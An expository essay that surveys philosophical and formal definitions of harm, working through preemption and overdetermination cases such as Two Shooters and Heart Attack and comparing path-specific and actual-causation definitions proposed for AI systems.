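Two Shooters is harder for Northcott because he understands causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. The obvious contrast to the first shot is that the first gunman holds fire. The victim would then die from the second shot, so the first gunman's shooting rather than holding fire does not cause the victim to die rather than survive. In Heart Attack, the contrast is no heart attack, and the victim would then be killed by the cannonball a moment later. On his account, neither event does the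 harm it seems to do. Contrasts let people choose among the things one agent could have done, and those choices don't include removing the second gunman or the cannonball.

Northcott admits that he hasn't solved the problem. He argues that people's judgements about preemption vary with how a case is described, so psychology might explain away the judgements that conflict with his account. He later defended the simple counterfactual theory of causation along similar lines. Bontly's definition may avoid the problem if it is combined with a different theory of causation. Beckers and colleagues combine the two in their formal definition, which can hold a backup fixed as it actually was.

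Explicit contrasts can also imply harms where there seem to be none. Suppose Batman has an excellent set of two golf clubs and a very good set of one. He gives Robin the single club, but would otherwise have given him the excellent pair. Giving Robin one club rather than none causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, since zero is even. In the closest world where Robin owns an even number, he has the excellent pair and is better off. Johansson and Risberg conclude that, on the most natural contrastive definition, giving Robin a club rather than nothing harms him. A defender could rule out contrasts between odd and even numbers, but would need a general rule about which states may serve as contrasts.

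### Worse off than before

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the historical-baseline account, on which harming people means making their situation worse than it was earlier. Batman was alive before the heart attack, and the heart attack caused him to be dead. The victim in Two Shooters was alive before the bullets struck. Neither comparison requires any claim about the cannonball or the other gunman.

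Whether an event is a cause could still depend partly on what would have happened without it. Zhou doesn't commit to a theory of causation, and relies on common-sense judgements about what causes what. He accepts that this means rejecting simple counterfactual theories of causation.

The counterfactual comparative account needs to assign the dead a level of welfare. Hanser denies that they have one, and concludes that no account that compares levels can explain why death is a harm. Northcott, defending comparisons in general, replies that being dead can have the value zero, as people seem to assume when they say that someone would be better off dead.

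Cases where someone prevents an improvement cause more trouble. In Johansson and Risberg's example Hampered Recovery, a boy called Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness. His mother doesn't want him to get well, so she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is then as well off as he was before the drug, but far worse off than he would have been without it. She has surely harmed him, and CCA easily accounts for this.

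The problem extends to killing. Suppose a patient is in temporary agony, with a momentary welfare of −5, but has thirty good years ahead. If death has a value of zero, killing the patient painlessly doesn't lower their momentary welfare. Zhou's account concerns harm in some respect, so he could say that the killing took away something good the patient still had, such as friendships. That would make the killing a harm in one respect, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the killing is such a great harm overall, which has much more to do with the thirty years.

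Zhou argues that the alleged counterexamples are not fatal, and Zhou's *What it means to suffer harm* defends the corresponding view of suffering harm against the objections that becoming worse off than before is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Backup causes don't affect a comparison with the past because it ignores what would have happened next. For the same reason, the comparison misses the boy's loss in Hampered Recovery, which consists entirely in what would have happened next.

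### Injuries that avert worse injuries

An event can cause one bad thing and prevent another. Pitcovski quotes a case from *Causal Accounts of Harming* in which the Riddler is about to spray tear gas in Batman's left eye, which would cause Batman 15 units of pain. The Joker can stop the Riddler by telling him to leave Batman alone. He can also stop him by spraying Batman's right eye, which would cause 10 units of pain, because he and the Riddler have agreed to leave at least one eye undamaged. Suppose the Joker sprays the right eye.

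If we count only the bad states an event causes, the spray is a harm of 10, even in a version of the story where the Joker has no other way to stop the Riddler. The spray may harm Batman in one respect, but it is not an overall harm, because he would have been 5 units worse off without it. One remedy, which Pitcovski traces to Earl Conee, is to count what an event prevents as well as what it causes. The spray is then an overall benefit of 15 − 10 = 5.

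Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object to applying this to the original story, where the Joker could have spoken to the Riddler. They find it intuitive that speaking would have benefited Batman overall and that spraying would have harmed him overall. Adding up costs and benefits gives a plausible answer when the injury is the only way to avert a worse one, but a less plausible answer when the agent could easily have averted both. Dark Knight raises a similar difficulty, since the attacker there could have left the victim alone, but in the Joker's case someone else poses the worse threat. Formal models of harm also give conflicting verdicts about averted injuries.

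### Harm as what an event explains

Pitcovski's own proposal replaces causing with explaining. He argues that CCA counts too much towards an event's harm, and gives the example of a town captured by an army. Unless the townspeople put one dead body outside the walls by midnight, the army will torture them all for life. A lottery picks Joseph, who takes a dose of poison that would kill an elephant, suffers terribly and dies. The question is how bad Joseph's death is for him, apart from the pain before it.

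To apply CCA, we have to imagine that Joseph didn't die. If the lottery had picked someone else, he would also have escaped the pain of the poison, so the comparison counts suffering that came before his death as part of the harm of dying. If he had somehow survived the poison, there would have been no body by midnight and the army would have tortured everyone, so his death counts as a great benefit. Pitcovski thinks neither comparison isolates what Joseph lost by dying.

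On Pitcovski's account, an event is harmful to the extent that the states that obtain, or fail to obtain, because of it make things worse for the person overall. Joseph's death explains why he had no later life, but not why the poison hurt. The account also includes non-causal explanations, so it covers a son who joins a cult against his mother's wishes. His joining explains the frustration of her desire but doesn't cause it, since his joining is itself what she didn't want.

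The account seems to deal with preemption easily. If one sniper's bullet kills someone and another sniper's bullet then hits the body, only the first shot explains the death and the lost years. But Pitcovski recognises that theories of explanation differ about such cases. If the first shot alone doesn't explain the lost years, he suggests, like Feit, that the two shots together harm the victim. He accepts that he would then have to answer the objections to plural harm.

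He has two replies to the case of the Joker's spray. One is to reject the intuition and accept that the spray benefits Batman overall. The other is that what the spraying explains depends on the alternative it is contrasted with. Spraying rather than speaking to the Riddler explains why Batman suffers at all, while spraying rather than not spraying explains why he suffers 10 units instead of 15.

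Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, suggest improvements to the account and then argue that even the improved version faces a dilemma. The dilemma concerns whether an event can explain why a state does not obtain only if that state would have obtained without the event. They argue that both answers cause problems.

Pitcovski's own examples show how each answer could go wrong. If the explanation requires that the state would otherwise have obtained, the first sniper's shot doesn't explain why the victim missed the following years, since the second sniper would have deprived the victim of them anyway. The backup is then again a reason to say that the shot did little harm. Pitcovski grants that, on this understanding of explanation, his account would lose its flexibility about preemption.

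Now suppose there is no such requirement. Someone dies in a car accident on the way into an amusement park, and so isn't on any of the rides an hour later. The death seems to explain why they weren't on the balloon, and also why they weren't on each of the other rides. Nobody could have been on all of them at once, so adding up the pleasures would greatly exaggerate the loss. Pitcovski answers that the death explains why the person was on no ride rather than on one of them, but doesn't explain why they weren't on any particular ride. This avoids adding up the pleasures but doesn't settle how much pleasure to count, and the natural way to settle that is to ask which ride the person would have taken.

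### Negative influence on well-being

Johansson and Risberg respond to these failures by no longer trying to define harm in terms of either causes or counterfactuals. On their view, for an event to harm a person is for it to adversely affect that person's well-being, and for it to benefit a person is for it to positively affect that person's well-being.

They support this with comparisons from outside ethics. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if something else would have affected it just as badly without the crash. An expert may believe that the economy is in bad shape, and would have lacked that belief only if the economy had been healthy, but the belief doesn't damage the economy. So they argue that whether one thing adversely affects another doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

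Harming someone isn't always a matter of causing something. A reciter's mediocre performance lowers the aesthetic value of a poetry reading, but it doesn't cause the reading to have less value in the way that a loud noise might cause someone to leave. The reading is less good in virtue of the performance. Philosophers call this relation grounding. One fact grounds another when it makes the other the case without causing it. Johansson and Risberg apply this idea to harm by supposing that the firing of certain nerve fibres in Batman grounds his pain but causes nothing. The firing seems to harm him, but causal accounts imply that it doesn't.

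A causal theorist could revise the account so that an event harms someone if it causes or grounds a harm. Johansson and Risberg reply that this doesn't explain what causing and grounding a harm have in common. They say their own view does, because on it both are ways of affecting well-being for the worse.

Their account gives the expected verdicts on many of the cases above. The Joker affects Batman's well-being adversely by spraying one eye, whatever the Joker would otherwise have done. The drug that stops Bamm-Bamm's recovery has an adverse effect too, but the first fan's pill does not. It is also natural to say that the heart attack affected Batman's well-being for the worse and that the cannonball, which hit a corpse, did not.

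Johansson and Risberg consider the objection that the analysis only redescribes the cases, because "adversely affects her well-being" is just another way of saying "harms her". They reply that if the two phrases mean the same, that counts in favour of the analysis. They also deny that "negatively affects" simply means "harms". A bad revision can negatively affect a poem, though nobody can harm a poem. They add that the analysis is informative because it connects harm with other kinds of bad influence and implies that CCA and the causal accounts are false.

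Johansson and Risberg count it as a merit that their account is unclear in cases where harm is unclear. For example, philosophers disagree about whether Batman harms Robin when he decides to keep some golf clubs that he was going to give him. They find it equally unclear whether Batman adversely affects Robin's well-being, as one would expect if harming someone is the same thing as adversely affecting their well-being.

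This is good evidence that the two ideas are closely linked, but it makes the account's agreement with people's intuitions less impressive. Anyone unsure whether one of two simultaneous shots harms the victim will be just as unsure whether it adversely affects the victim's well-being. A defender of CCA can also dispute the crash example by saying that if the economy would have been in the same state anyway, the crash made it no worse. The comparison then repeats the disagreement about preemption without settling it. The account does identify what critics think CCA leaves out, and it shows that they can consistently reject CCA without a formula to replace it, but it doesn't explain why a backup should be irrelevant.

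Johansson and Risberg concede that their account is in some sense less informative than its rivals, and suggest that philosophers who hoped for more may have to adjust their expectations. People who need a definition that machines can apply, as Beckers and colleagues do, can less easily accept that answer.

### What makes it the case that someone is harmed

Even if an event harms someone by adversely affecting their well-being, we can still ask what makes this true. Johansson and Risberg suspect that there is no single answer. Sometimes an event affects someone adversely partly because it causes something bad, sometimes partly because the person would have been better off without it, and sometimes because it is part of something bad. On this view, CCA is wrong to define harm by only one of the things that can make an event harmful.

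Thieme gives grounding a larger role. His challenge in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* concerns what harm depends on, as well as which events a theory counts as harmful.

A repaired account of Two Shooters can illustrate the difference between the two complaints. Suppose the account counts the first shot as a harm because the victim would have been better off if neither gunman had fired. This verdict matches intuition, but it seems odd that the first shot should be harmful because of a comparison that also removes the second. The first bullet's path and the wound it made seem more relevant. An account can therefore agree with intuition about which events are harmful and still be wrong about why they are.

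Thieme proposes a new account of harm and benefit intended to meet this challenge, which he claims no version of the counterfactual account can meet. If he is right, it would not be enough to find a more suitable world to compare with the actual one, as most of the repairs try to do, even if the comparison always gave the right verdict.

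## Measuring harm along chosen causal paths

An AI system meant to avoid harming people needs a definition of harm that it can compute, even if philosophers never agree on what grounds harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson give one in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), using structural causal models. Their definition extends CCA by having the user choose an action to compare with and the causal paths along which to make the comparison.

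### Harm against a default action

In its basic form, the definition compares what an agent did with a default action, which need not be doing nothing. For a drug the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment. The harm of an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y′. (An integral replaces the sum if outcomes vary continuously.)

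- a is the action the agent took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning everything in the model that the action can't influence.
- y is the outcome that in fact occurred, and Y(ā) is the outcome that the default would have produced.
- P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given what actually happened.
- U is the affected person's utility, a number for how good a situation is by that person's own preferences.
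- max{0, …} counts the loss if the person would have been better off under the default, and counts nothing otherwise.

To calculate the harm, one infers the hidden factors in the case, such as a patient's allergies, from what happened. One then works out what the default would have led to with the same factors. Swapping the utilities of the two outcomes in the calculation gives the action's benefit.

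Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of the first treatment is 0, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. But half of the patients who die of the allergic reaction would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm of the second treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the increase in the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

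Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. They propose giving harm extra weight in the agent's objective.

The calculation needs a model of why patients respond as they do. Survival rates alone give only an upper limit on the expected harm, which is the smaller of the untreated survival rate and the death rate under treatment. That limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so it doesn't show that one of them is harmless.

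Choosing the right default is enough to handle Dark Knight, since the user can compare the choking with Knight's leaving Phil alone. This choice doesn't help when the backup is another person.

### Alice robs Bob before Eve can

In the example Richens and colleagues use for preemption, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, let E be 1 if Eve does, and let B be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. Then

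E = 1 − A, and B = 1 − (A or E).

Bob's utility is B, and the default is that Alice doesn't rob him. This is the case of the two bicycle thieves with different names, and the basic formula gives the same verdict as CCA. Under the default, A = 0, so E = 1 and B = 0, which is also B's actual value. The harm is therefore max{0, 0 − 0} = 0.

Richens and colleagues think that people who say Alice harmed Bob mean what her act did to him directly, apart from its effect on Eve. They therefore give a more general definition that lets the user choose which arrows of the causal diagram to include. The default action affects the other variables only along those arrows. Along a blocked arrow, a variable still receives the value that its cause actually had. In the robbery, the user blocks the arrow from Alice's act to Eve's.

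1. In the equation for B, set A to 0, as before.
2. In the equation for E, leave A at its actual value of 1. Then E = 1 − 1 = 0, so Eve stays away, as she actually did.
3. Now B = 1 − (0 or 0) = 1, and Bob's utility is 1.
4. The harm is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

This is the intuitive answer, but it comes from a comparison that CCA doesn't use. In the comparison case, Alice doesn't rob Bob and Eve still stays away. In the closest world where Alice leaves him alone, Eve takes the clubs. Richens and colleagues present their analysis as a way to resolve CCA's problem cases, but a philosopher who defines CCA by the closest world would say that they have replaced the account.

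The answer also depends on holding Eve's action fixed at what she actually did. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, separate direct from indirect harm too, but they measure direct harm by holding the intermediate variable at the value it would have had under the default. In the robbery, they would suppose that Eve robs Bob whether or not Alice does. Bob then loses the clubs either way, so the direct harm is 0. The indirect harm compares Eve staying away with Eve robbing Bob, given that Alice robs him in both cases. This is also 0, so the total is 0. Both methods isolate a direct effect, and the equations give no reason to prefer either.

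Yan and colleagues designed their measure for a different purpose, to estimate what share of people a policy makes worse off and by which route. They apply it to an American experiment in which offering poor families housing vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. They estimate that the offer worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults through routes other than neighbourhood poverty. The share harmed through neighbourhood poverty could be anything from 0 to 97%. The ranges are this wide even in a randomised trial because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the offer.

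The harms along separate paths also need not add up to the total harm. In an example from the same paper, a treatment lowers the welfare of half the population directly and restores it indirectly, and does the reverse for the other half. No one's welfare changes overall, so the total harm is zero, yet each path harms half the people.

### Why no path helps in Two Shooters

Richens and colleagues don't discuss Two Shooters, but the result follows from their definition. As before, let D = A or B. Let the victim's utility be 1 − D, and let each shooter's default be to hold fire.

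The second shooter's decision doesn't depend on the first shot, so B is part of the context, which the definition keeps the same in both situations. The comparison is then the same as CCA's, and each shot has a harm of 0.

Blocking a path doesn't change this result either. The only arrow from the first shot goes to the death. If the user includes it, the harm is 0, as in the basic form. If the user blocks it, the equation for D still receives the actual value A = 1, so the victim still dies and the harm is again 0. Blocking a path helped in Bob's case because it held Eve at what she actually did, which was nothing, but here the second shooter actually fired.

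To get a harm of 1, one has to treat the two shots as a single action whose default is that both shooters hold fire. Then A = 0 and B = 0, so D = 0 and the victim's utility rises from 0 to 1. This harm belongs to the pair, and each shot still has a harm of 0. (If both shooters fired on a commander's signal, the signal has a harm of 1 without any joint default, since neither would have fired without it.)

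A joint default is a form of plural harm and has some of the same difficulties. Adding the blackbird's song to the joint action also gives a harm of 1, so anyone using a joint default needs a rule that excludes the song. Petersson could also object that the joint action would not have occurred if only one shooter had held fire, and with that default the harm is 0.

Richens and colleagues say that their definition can be extended to several agents, but they write out the extension only for one agent making a series of decisions. The closest recent work on several agents measures causal responsibility, not harm, and it also gives scores of zero in cases of overdetermination. In an example from *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), two agents accelerate towards a third standing still between them. Each gets a score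 of 0 for restricting the third agent's movements, because the other would have hit it anyway.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, handle overdetermination by resetting a whole group to its default moves together. They simulate a robot crossing the path of some pedestrians on a grid, where everyone's default is to stay still. The robot and one pedestrian each rule out the same two moves for another pedestrian. Those moves would have been available if both of them had stayed still, but not if only one had, so the pair gets a positive score while each scores 0 alone. To find the responsible groups, George and colleagues test single agents, then pairs, then larger groups, and set agents aside once they have found a responsible group that includes them. This works much like Feit's requirement that a harmful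 group contain no smaller harmful group.

Another definition, from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), makes each shooter individually responsible. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the outcome is avoidable when the strategies of some group of other agents are held fixed, but certain once this agent's strategy is fixed too. The group can be empty. If nobody's strategy is fixed, the victim might live, and once either shooter is set to fire, the victim is certain to die, so each shooter is responsible. But if Eve's strategy is to rob Bob unless Alice does, that strategy alone also guarantees that he loses his clubs. Eve is then responsible for a robbery she never carried out, much as Feit's theory includes the second bicycle thief's decision in the harmful group.

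### What Heart Attack needs

Richens and colleagues note that the basic definition extends easily to natural events, with the event in place of the action. If we model Heart Attack with only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, the model has the same equation as Two Shooters, and the heart attack's harm is 0 whichever paths we choose. To get a different answer, we have to include in the model which of the two killed Batman.

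Richens and colleagues do something similar in a second model of the robbery, which has separate variables for Alice's robbery and Eve's and represents their order in time. For Heart Attack, let H be 1 if the heart attack occurs and C be 1 if someone fires the cannonball. Let K be 1 if the heart attack kills Batman, and L be 1 if the cannonball does. Then

K = H, L = C and not K, and D = K or L.

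Under the equation for L, the cannonball can kill Batman only if the heart attack hasn't. In fact H = 1 and C = 1, so K = 1, L = 0 and D = 1. Without the heart attack, K = 0, so L = 1 and Batman still dies. Leaving aside the pain and the extra moment of life, the total harm is 0.

If we block the arrow from K to L, the equation for L still uses K = 1, so L stays at 0. Without the heart attack, K = 0 in the equation for D, so Batman lives, and the heart attack's harm is 1. The cannonball's harm is 0 with or without the blocked arrow, because the heart attack kills him anyway. The same model fits Late Shooter, with the fatal shot in place of the heart attack and the shot into the corpse in place of the cannonball. It implies that only the first gunman harmed the victim, a result the theories of plural harm couldn't produce.

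| Event | Default | Harm along all paths | Blocked path | Harm with that path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's robbery | Alice doesn't rob Bob | 0 | From Alice's act to Eve's | 1 |
| One shot in Two Shooters | That shooter holds fire | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Both shots together | Both hold fire | 1 | None needed | – |
| Batman's heart attack | No heart attack | 0 | From death by heart attack to death by cannonball | 1 |
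| The cannonball | Nobody fires it | 0 | From death by heart attack to death by cannonball | 0 |

The comparison is stranger here than in the robbery. We can easily imagine Eve staying at home, but here we have to imagine a cannonball flying at a living man and somehow not killing him. To count the full harm of the heart attack, the causal-counterfactual account also needed a comparison that ruled out death by the cannonball.

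The verdict is also very sensitive to timing. Extra variables don't help in Two Shooters, because neither bullet stops the other from killing, so there is still no arrow between them to block. But if the first bullet arrives a thousandth of a second earlier, there is an arrow to block, and the harm of the first shot can rise from 0 to 1. Yet the victim's death is hardly different, and neither shooter has behaved differently in any way that seems to matter.

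### Harm as a query with inputs

Richens and colleagues treat harm as a query that takes a causal model, a utility function, a default and, optionally, a set of paths. They don't say which default or paths are correct. They compare harm to the effect of a medical treatment. A drug has no effect size until someone specifies whether it is being compared with a placebo or with another drug, and the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine which comparison to make.

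They make the same point about paths with a badly designed trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. One can ask how much better off the treated patients are in total, or how much good the drug does, setting aside the difference in care. Both questions have definite answers, but "how beneficial is the drug?" could mean either.

The default isn't necessarily the right thing to do, either. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, comparing the treatment with the one the guidelines recommend gives a harm of zero, since they are the same. Richens and colleagues think that someone asking whether the treatment harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment.

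With more than two options, the choice of default can affect which option looks best. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example about tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who starts with no treatment and switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms will move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

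This circle depends on counting patients without regard to how much each gains or loses, and on changing the default at each step. Sawant and Stensrud score the six possible outcomes from 1 to 6, which gives all three options an average of 3.5. Expected benefit and expected harm are therefore equal in every pairing, by an equality that Richens and colleagues prove. If the default is fixed, each treatment has a single figure for harm, and single figures can't form a circle. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm between pairs of actions, but measures the size of the loss as well as the share of people who suffer it.

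Choosing paths is harder to compare with ordinary medical practice. Beckers and colleagues, who have a rival definition of harm, object that Richens and colleagues don't explain when to use a path-specific analysis. *Counterfactual harm* comes closest to a rule when it says to leave out paths that run through other agents' actions if the aim is to find out how harmful an act is in itself. That rule gives the right answer about Alice, but it doesn't cover the cannonball, which isn't an agent's action once it is in flight.

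Used as a general rule, this measure would also excuse people who harm others through someone else. Suppose Alice pays a killer to shoot Bob, and the killer would not have shot him otherwise. If we block the path from the payment to the shooting, the killer still shoots and Bob still dies, so the payment has a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues can reply that total harm is the relevant measure here. That is surely right, but anyone choosing between the two measures seems to know already that Alice harmed Bob.

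A test in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) suggests a less arbitrary rule, though it concerns causation, not harm. The test removes an actual cause together with every action whose effect it preempted, then checks whether the outcome still follows. In Heart Attack, the test removes both the heart attack and the cannonball, and Batman lives. Applied to harm, the rule would be to also remove whatever the actual cause preempted. But one has to identify the actual cause first, so a theory of causation would make the choice that Richens and colleagues leave to the user.

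## Defining harm by actual causation and a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a theory of causation to make the choice that Richens and colleagues leave to the user. On their definition, an event harms a person only if it is an actual cause of an outcome in which the person's welfare is below a default level. An event is an actual cause if it brought about the outcome, even if something else would have done so in its absence.

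Their example of the drone that bombs refugees whom rebels were about to kill shows why they think machines need such a definition. The drone can't tell which of two neighbouring camps is the refugees', and its decision depends only on their expected welfare. The refugees will die if it does nothing, but bombing one of the camps might hit the rebels and save the refugees. A drone that avoided only what counts as harm under CCA would therefore have no reason not to bomb.

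### The conditions for causing and for harming

For causation, they use the "modified" Halpern-Pearl definition, which Joseph Halpern published in 2015 as a revision of definitions he had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, as Rosenberg and Glymour explain in *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, one event causes another if changing the first would have changed the second, provided that some other things had stayed the same. Beckers and colleagues add explicit contrasts. On their version, X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ if and only if

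1. X = x and o both happened;
2. there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X to x′ while holding those variables at their actual values would have led to o′; and
3. nothing in the cause is superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several. If a cause consists of several events, each is "part of a cause". If the set in the second condition is empty, that condition is the but-for test.

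The definition of harm adds a utility for each outcome and a default utility. X = x harms a person if and only if

1. the actual outcome has a lower utility for the person than the default; and
2. for some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, X = x rather than x′ caused the actual outcome rather than o′.

(A further condition, which defines "strict harm", matters when the alternative would have been even worse.)

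Unlike the counterfactual comparative account (CCA), this definition only requires that the better outcome would have followed without the event if some variables had kept their actual values. Those variables don't have to be chosen in advance, as paths do for path-specific harm, because the event is a cause if holding at least one set of them fixed gives the better outcome.

Searching for such a set can be slow, since a model with n variables has 2ⁿ sets to consider. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem in NP. They expect most practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

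### Heart Attack and the drone

In Heart Attack, H and C again stand for the heart attack and the cannonball. Let S be 1 if Batman dies of the heart attack, and let K now be 1 if the cannonball kills him. The equations of Beckers and colleagues are

S = H, K = C and not S, and D = S or K.

In the actual case, H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. Let being alive have a utility of 1 and being dead a utility of 0, and let the default utility be 1.

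1. The heart attack and the death both happened.
2. Set H to 0 and hold K at 0, since the cannonball did not in fact kill him. Then S = 0, so D = 0 and Batman lives.
3. The heart attack is a single event, so nothing in the cause is superfluous.
4. Batman's actual utility, 0, is below the default, and the contrasting outcome has a utility of 1.

So the heart attack harms Batman, but the cannonball does not, because he would still have died of the heart attack if the cannonball had missed. The cannonball is not part of a cause either. Removing both events would save him, but the pair fails the third condition because the heart attack meets the first two by itself.

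The same equations fit the drone case, with the bombs in place of the heart attack and the rebels in place of the cannonball. We keep "the rebels kill the refugees" false, as it actually was, and remove the bombing. The refugees then live, so if the default is that they are alive, the drone harmed them. In the bicycle case, we keep fixed that the second thief stays at home, and only the first theft harms the owner. The second thief's decision, which is in the harmful group on Feit's theory, isn't part of any cause.

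As with path-specific harm, these results depend on including variables for how the victim dies. Without them, the heart attack would be only part of a cause. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can disagree about which variables to include, but argue that an explicit model at least shows what they disagree about. Still, critics could object that users of this account can pick the variables that suit them, just as they might object that users of path-specific harm can pick the path that suits them.

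Holding facts fixed can also produce combinations that nobody could have brought about. Beckers and colleagues describe someone who must choose which of two children will live, and who would be equally badly off either way. The person chooses the first child. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice to the second child, both children live. Beckers and colleagues accept that the choice therefore harms the person who makes it, and that the opposite choice would have done so too. Losing a child is a harm, but it seems more natural to attribute it to whatever forced the choice than to the choice itself, since no better option existed.

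However, the account can handle backup causes only if it holds some facts fixed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Beckers and colleagues as an example of a causal account and proposes a formal measure of causal harm for an AI's decisions. The measure takes cases in which a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome and computes how the other decision would have turned out, holding no other variables fixed. If the drone's baseline is to do nothing, the rebels kill the refugees in every case, so there are no harmless cases to start from and the measure is undefined.

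### Two Shooters, Deadly Mixture and Late Shooter

Beckers and colleagues don't discuss these three cases, so the verdicts below are derivations from their definition and not claims of theirs.

In Two Shooters, D = A or B. If we set A to 0, the victim still dies, whether or not we hold B at its actual value of 1, because the second shot kills. The first shot is therefore not an actual cause of the death, and neither is the second. If we set both A and B to 0, the victim lives. Since changing either one alone would not have been enough, the pair is an actual cause and therefore harms the victim. Each shot is part of that cause but does no harm by itself.

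In Deadly Mixture, two injections (A and B) kill only in combination, so the equation for the victim's death is D = A and B. If either injection had not been given, the victim would have lived. Each injection is a cause of the death, and each harms the victim. The pair taken together does not count as harming the victim, because it contains a smaller cause.

Late Shooter works like Heart Attack. The first gunman's shot kills the victim. If we hold fixed that the second gunman's shot did not, the victim would have lived without the first shot, so the first shot harms the victim. The second shot, which hits a corpse, is neither a cause of the death nor part of a cause.

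The minimal plurality account agrees with the definition about the first two cases because its conditions are almost the same. However, it lacks the step of holding other facts fixed, and that step excludes the second gunman in Late Shooter. We therefore learn more about what someone did from knowing that they were part of a cause than from knowing that they belonged to a minimal harmful group.

The agreement about Deadly Mixture is a problem for the definition. Carlson and colleagues objected that the two injections are a clearer example of harming together than the two shots are, and their objection applies equally here, since the definition implies that the two injections together did not cause the death. Beckers and colleagues could reply that the third condition only keeps irrelevant events out of a cause, and that listing each injection separately leaves nothing out. But then "the pair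 is not a cause" would mean something much weaker than it does in ordinary English.

In Painkillers, Z's welfare is 90 with two pills, 100 with one and 40 with none, and Feit's rule for combining harms implies that the two pills are both harmful and beneficial overall. Beckers and colleagues can avoid this contradiction. *Quantifying Harm* counts something as a benefit only if it leads to a utility above a default, which is never lower than the default for harm, so no outcome can be both below the harm default and above the benefit default. But the choice of default then leaves out either the harm or the benefit. If both defaults are 100, each pill harms Z, and curing a terrible headache is not a benefit. If both are 40, the two pills benefit Z, and neither does any harm by adding heartburn.

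The same paper measures how much harm an event does. For each contrasting outcome, it takes the lower of that outcome's utility and the default, then subtracts the actual utility. The harm is the largest result, or zero if there is no suitable cause. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pair of shots in Two Shooters does a harm of 100, while each individual shot does none.

The wording of the third condition matters in Torturers, where two people press buttons and the victim suffers 100 units of pain. X's press by itself caused 100 units rather than 75, but only the two presses together caused 100 rather than none. The pair therefore does a harm of 100, as on Feit's quantified version. But for a proof about computation, Beckers and colleagues restate the definition so that no smaller part of a harmful cause may itself be harmful to any degree. On that wording, the pair doesn't count as a harmful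 cause because X's press is itself harmful, and Y has no part in the harm. The two wordings agree when there are only two possible outcomes, as in most of their examples.

### How the theory of causation decides Two Shooters

Beckers and colleagues say that most of their work would carry over unchanged to other definitions of actual causation. Two Shooters is an exception.

Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, distinguishes two families of definitions. Definitions in the first family, such as Halpern's modified definition, let us hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Those in the second, such as Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, also let us set other factors to values they did not have. Each shooter's shot is a cause of the victim's death under the second kind of definition, because the death would have depended on that shot if the other shooter had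 not fired.

Without a further condition, this definition would count too many events as causes. If the first thief had not taken the bicycle, its loss would have depended on the second thief's decision, even though the second thief never left home. The 2005 definition therefore also requires the supposed cause to produce the effect when the events in between happen as they actually did. Each shot in Two Shooters meets this condition, but the second thief's decision does not, because the bicycle stays in the yard if the first thief does not take it and the second stays home.

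If we define harm using this definition of a cause, each shooter harms the victim to the full extent, which matches many people's judgement about the case. But the harms again sum to more than the victim's loss, and their number grows with the number of people involved. In Fischer's example, eight members of an eleven-member board oppose a policy and three support it. On the permissive definition, each of the eight opposing votes is a cause of the policy's rejection, though changing one vote would have made no difference. On the modified definition, any three opposing votes together are a cause, since three more supporters would have given the policy a majority. If someone is hurt because the board rejected a safety rule, there are eight individual harms on the permissive definition and 56 plural harms on the modified one, one for each possible group of three opposing votes.

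The modified definition faces a harder objection, which Fischer takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader and a henchman shoot an enemy at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does, so the enemy would have survived if the leader had not fired, and the leader's shot is a cause by the but-for test. The henchman's shot is not a cause, because the leader's bullet would have killed the enemy anyway. It isn't even part of a cause, because the leader's shot passes the test by itself and the pair of shots is therefore not minimal. The definition therefore implies that the leader harms the enemy and the henchman has no part in it, although the henchman's bullet does exactly what one of the bullets does in Two Shooters and the only difference is that he was following the leader.

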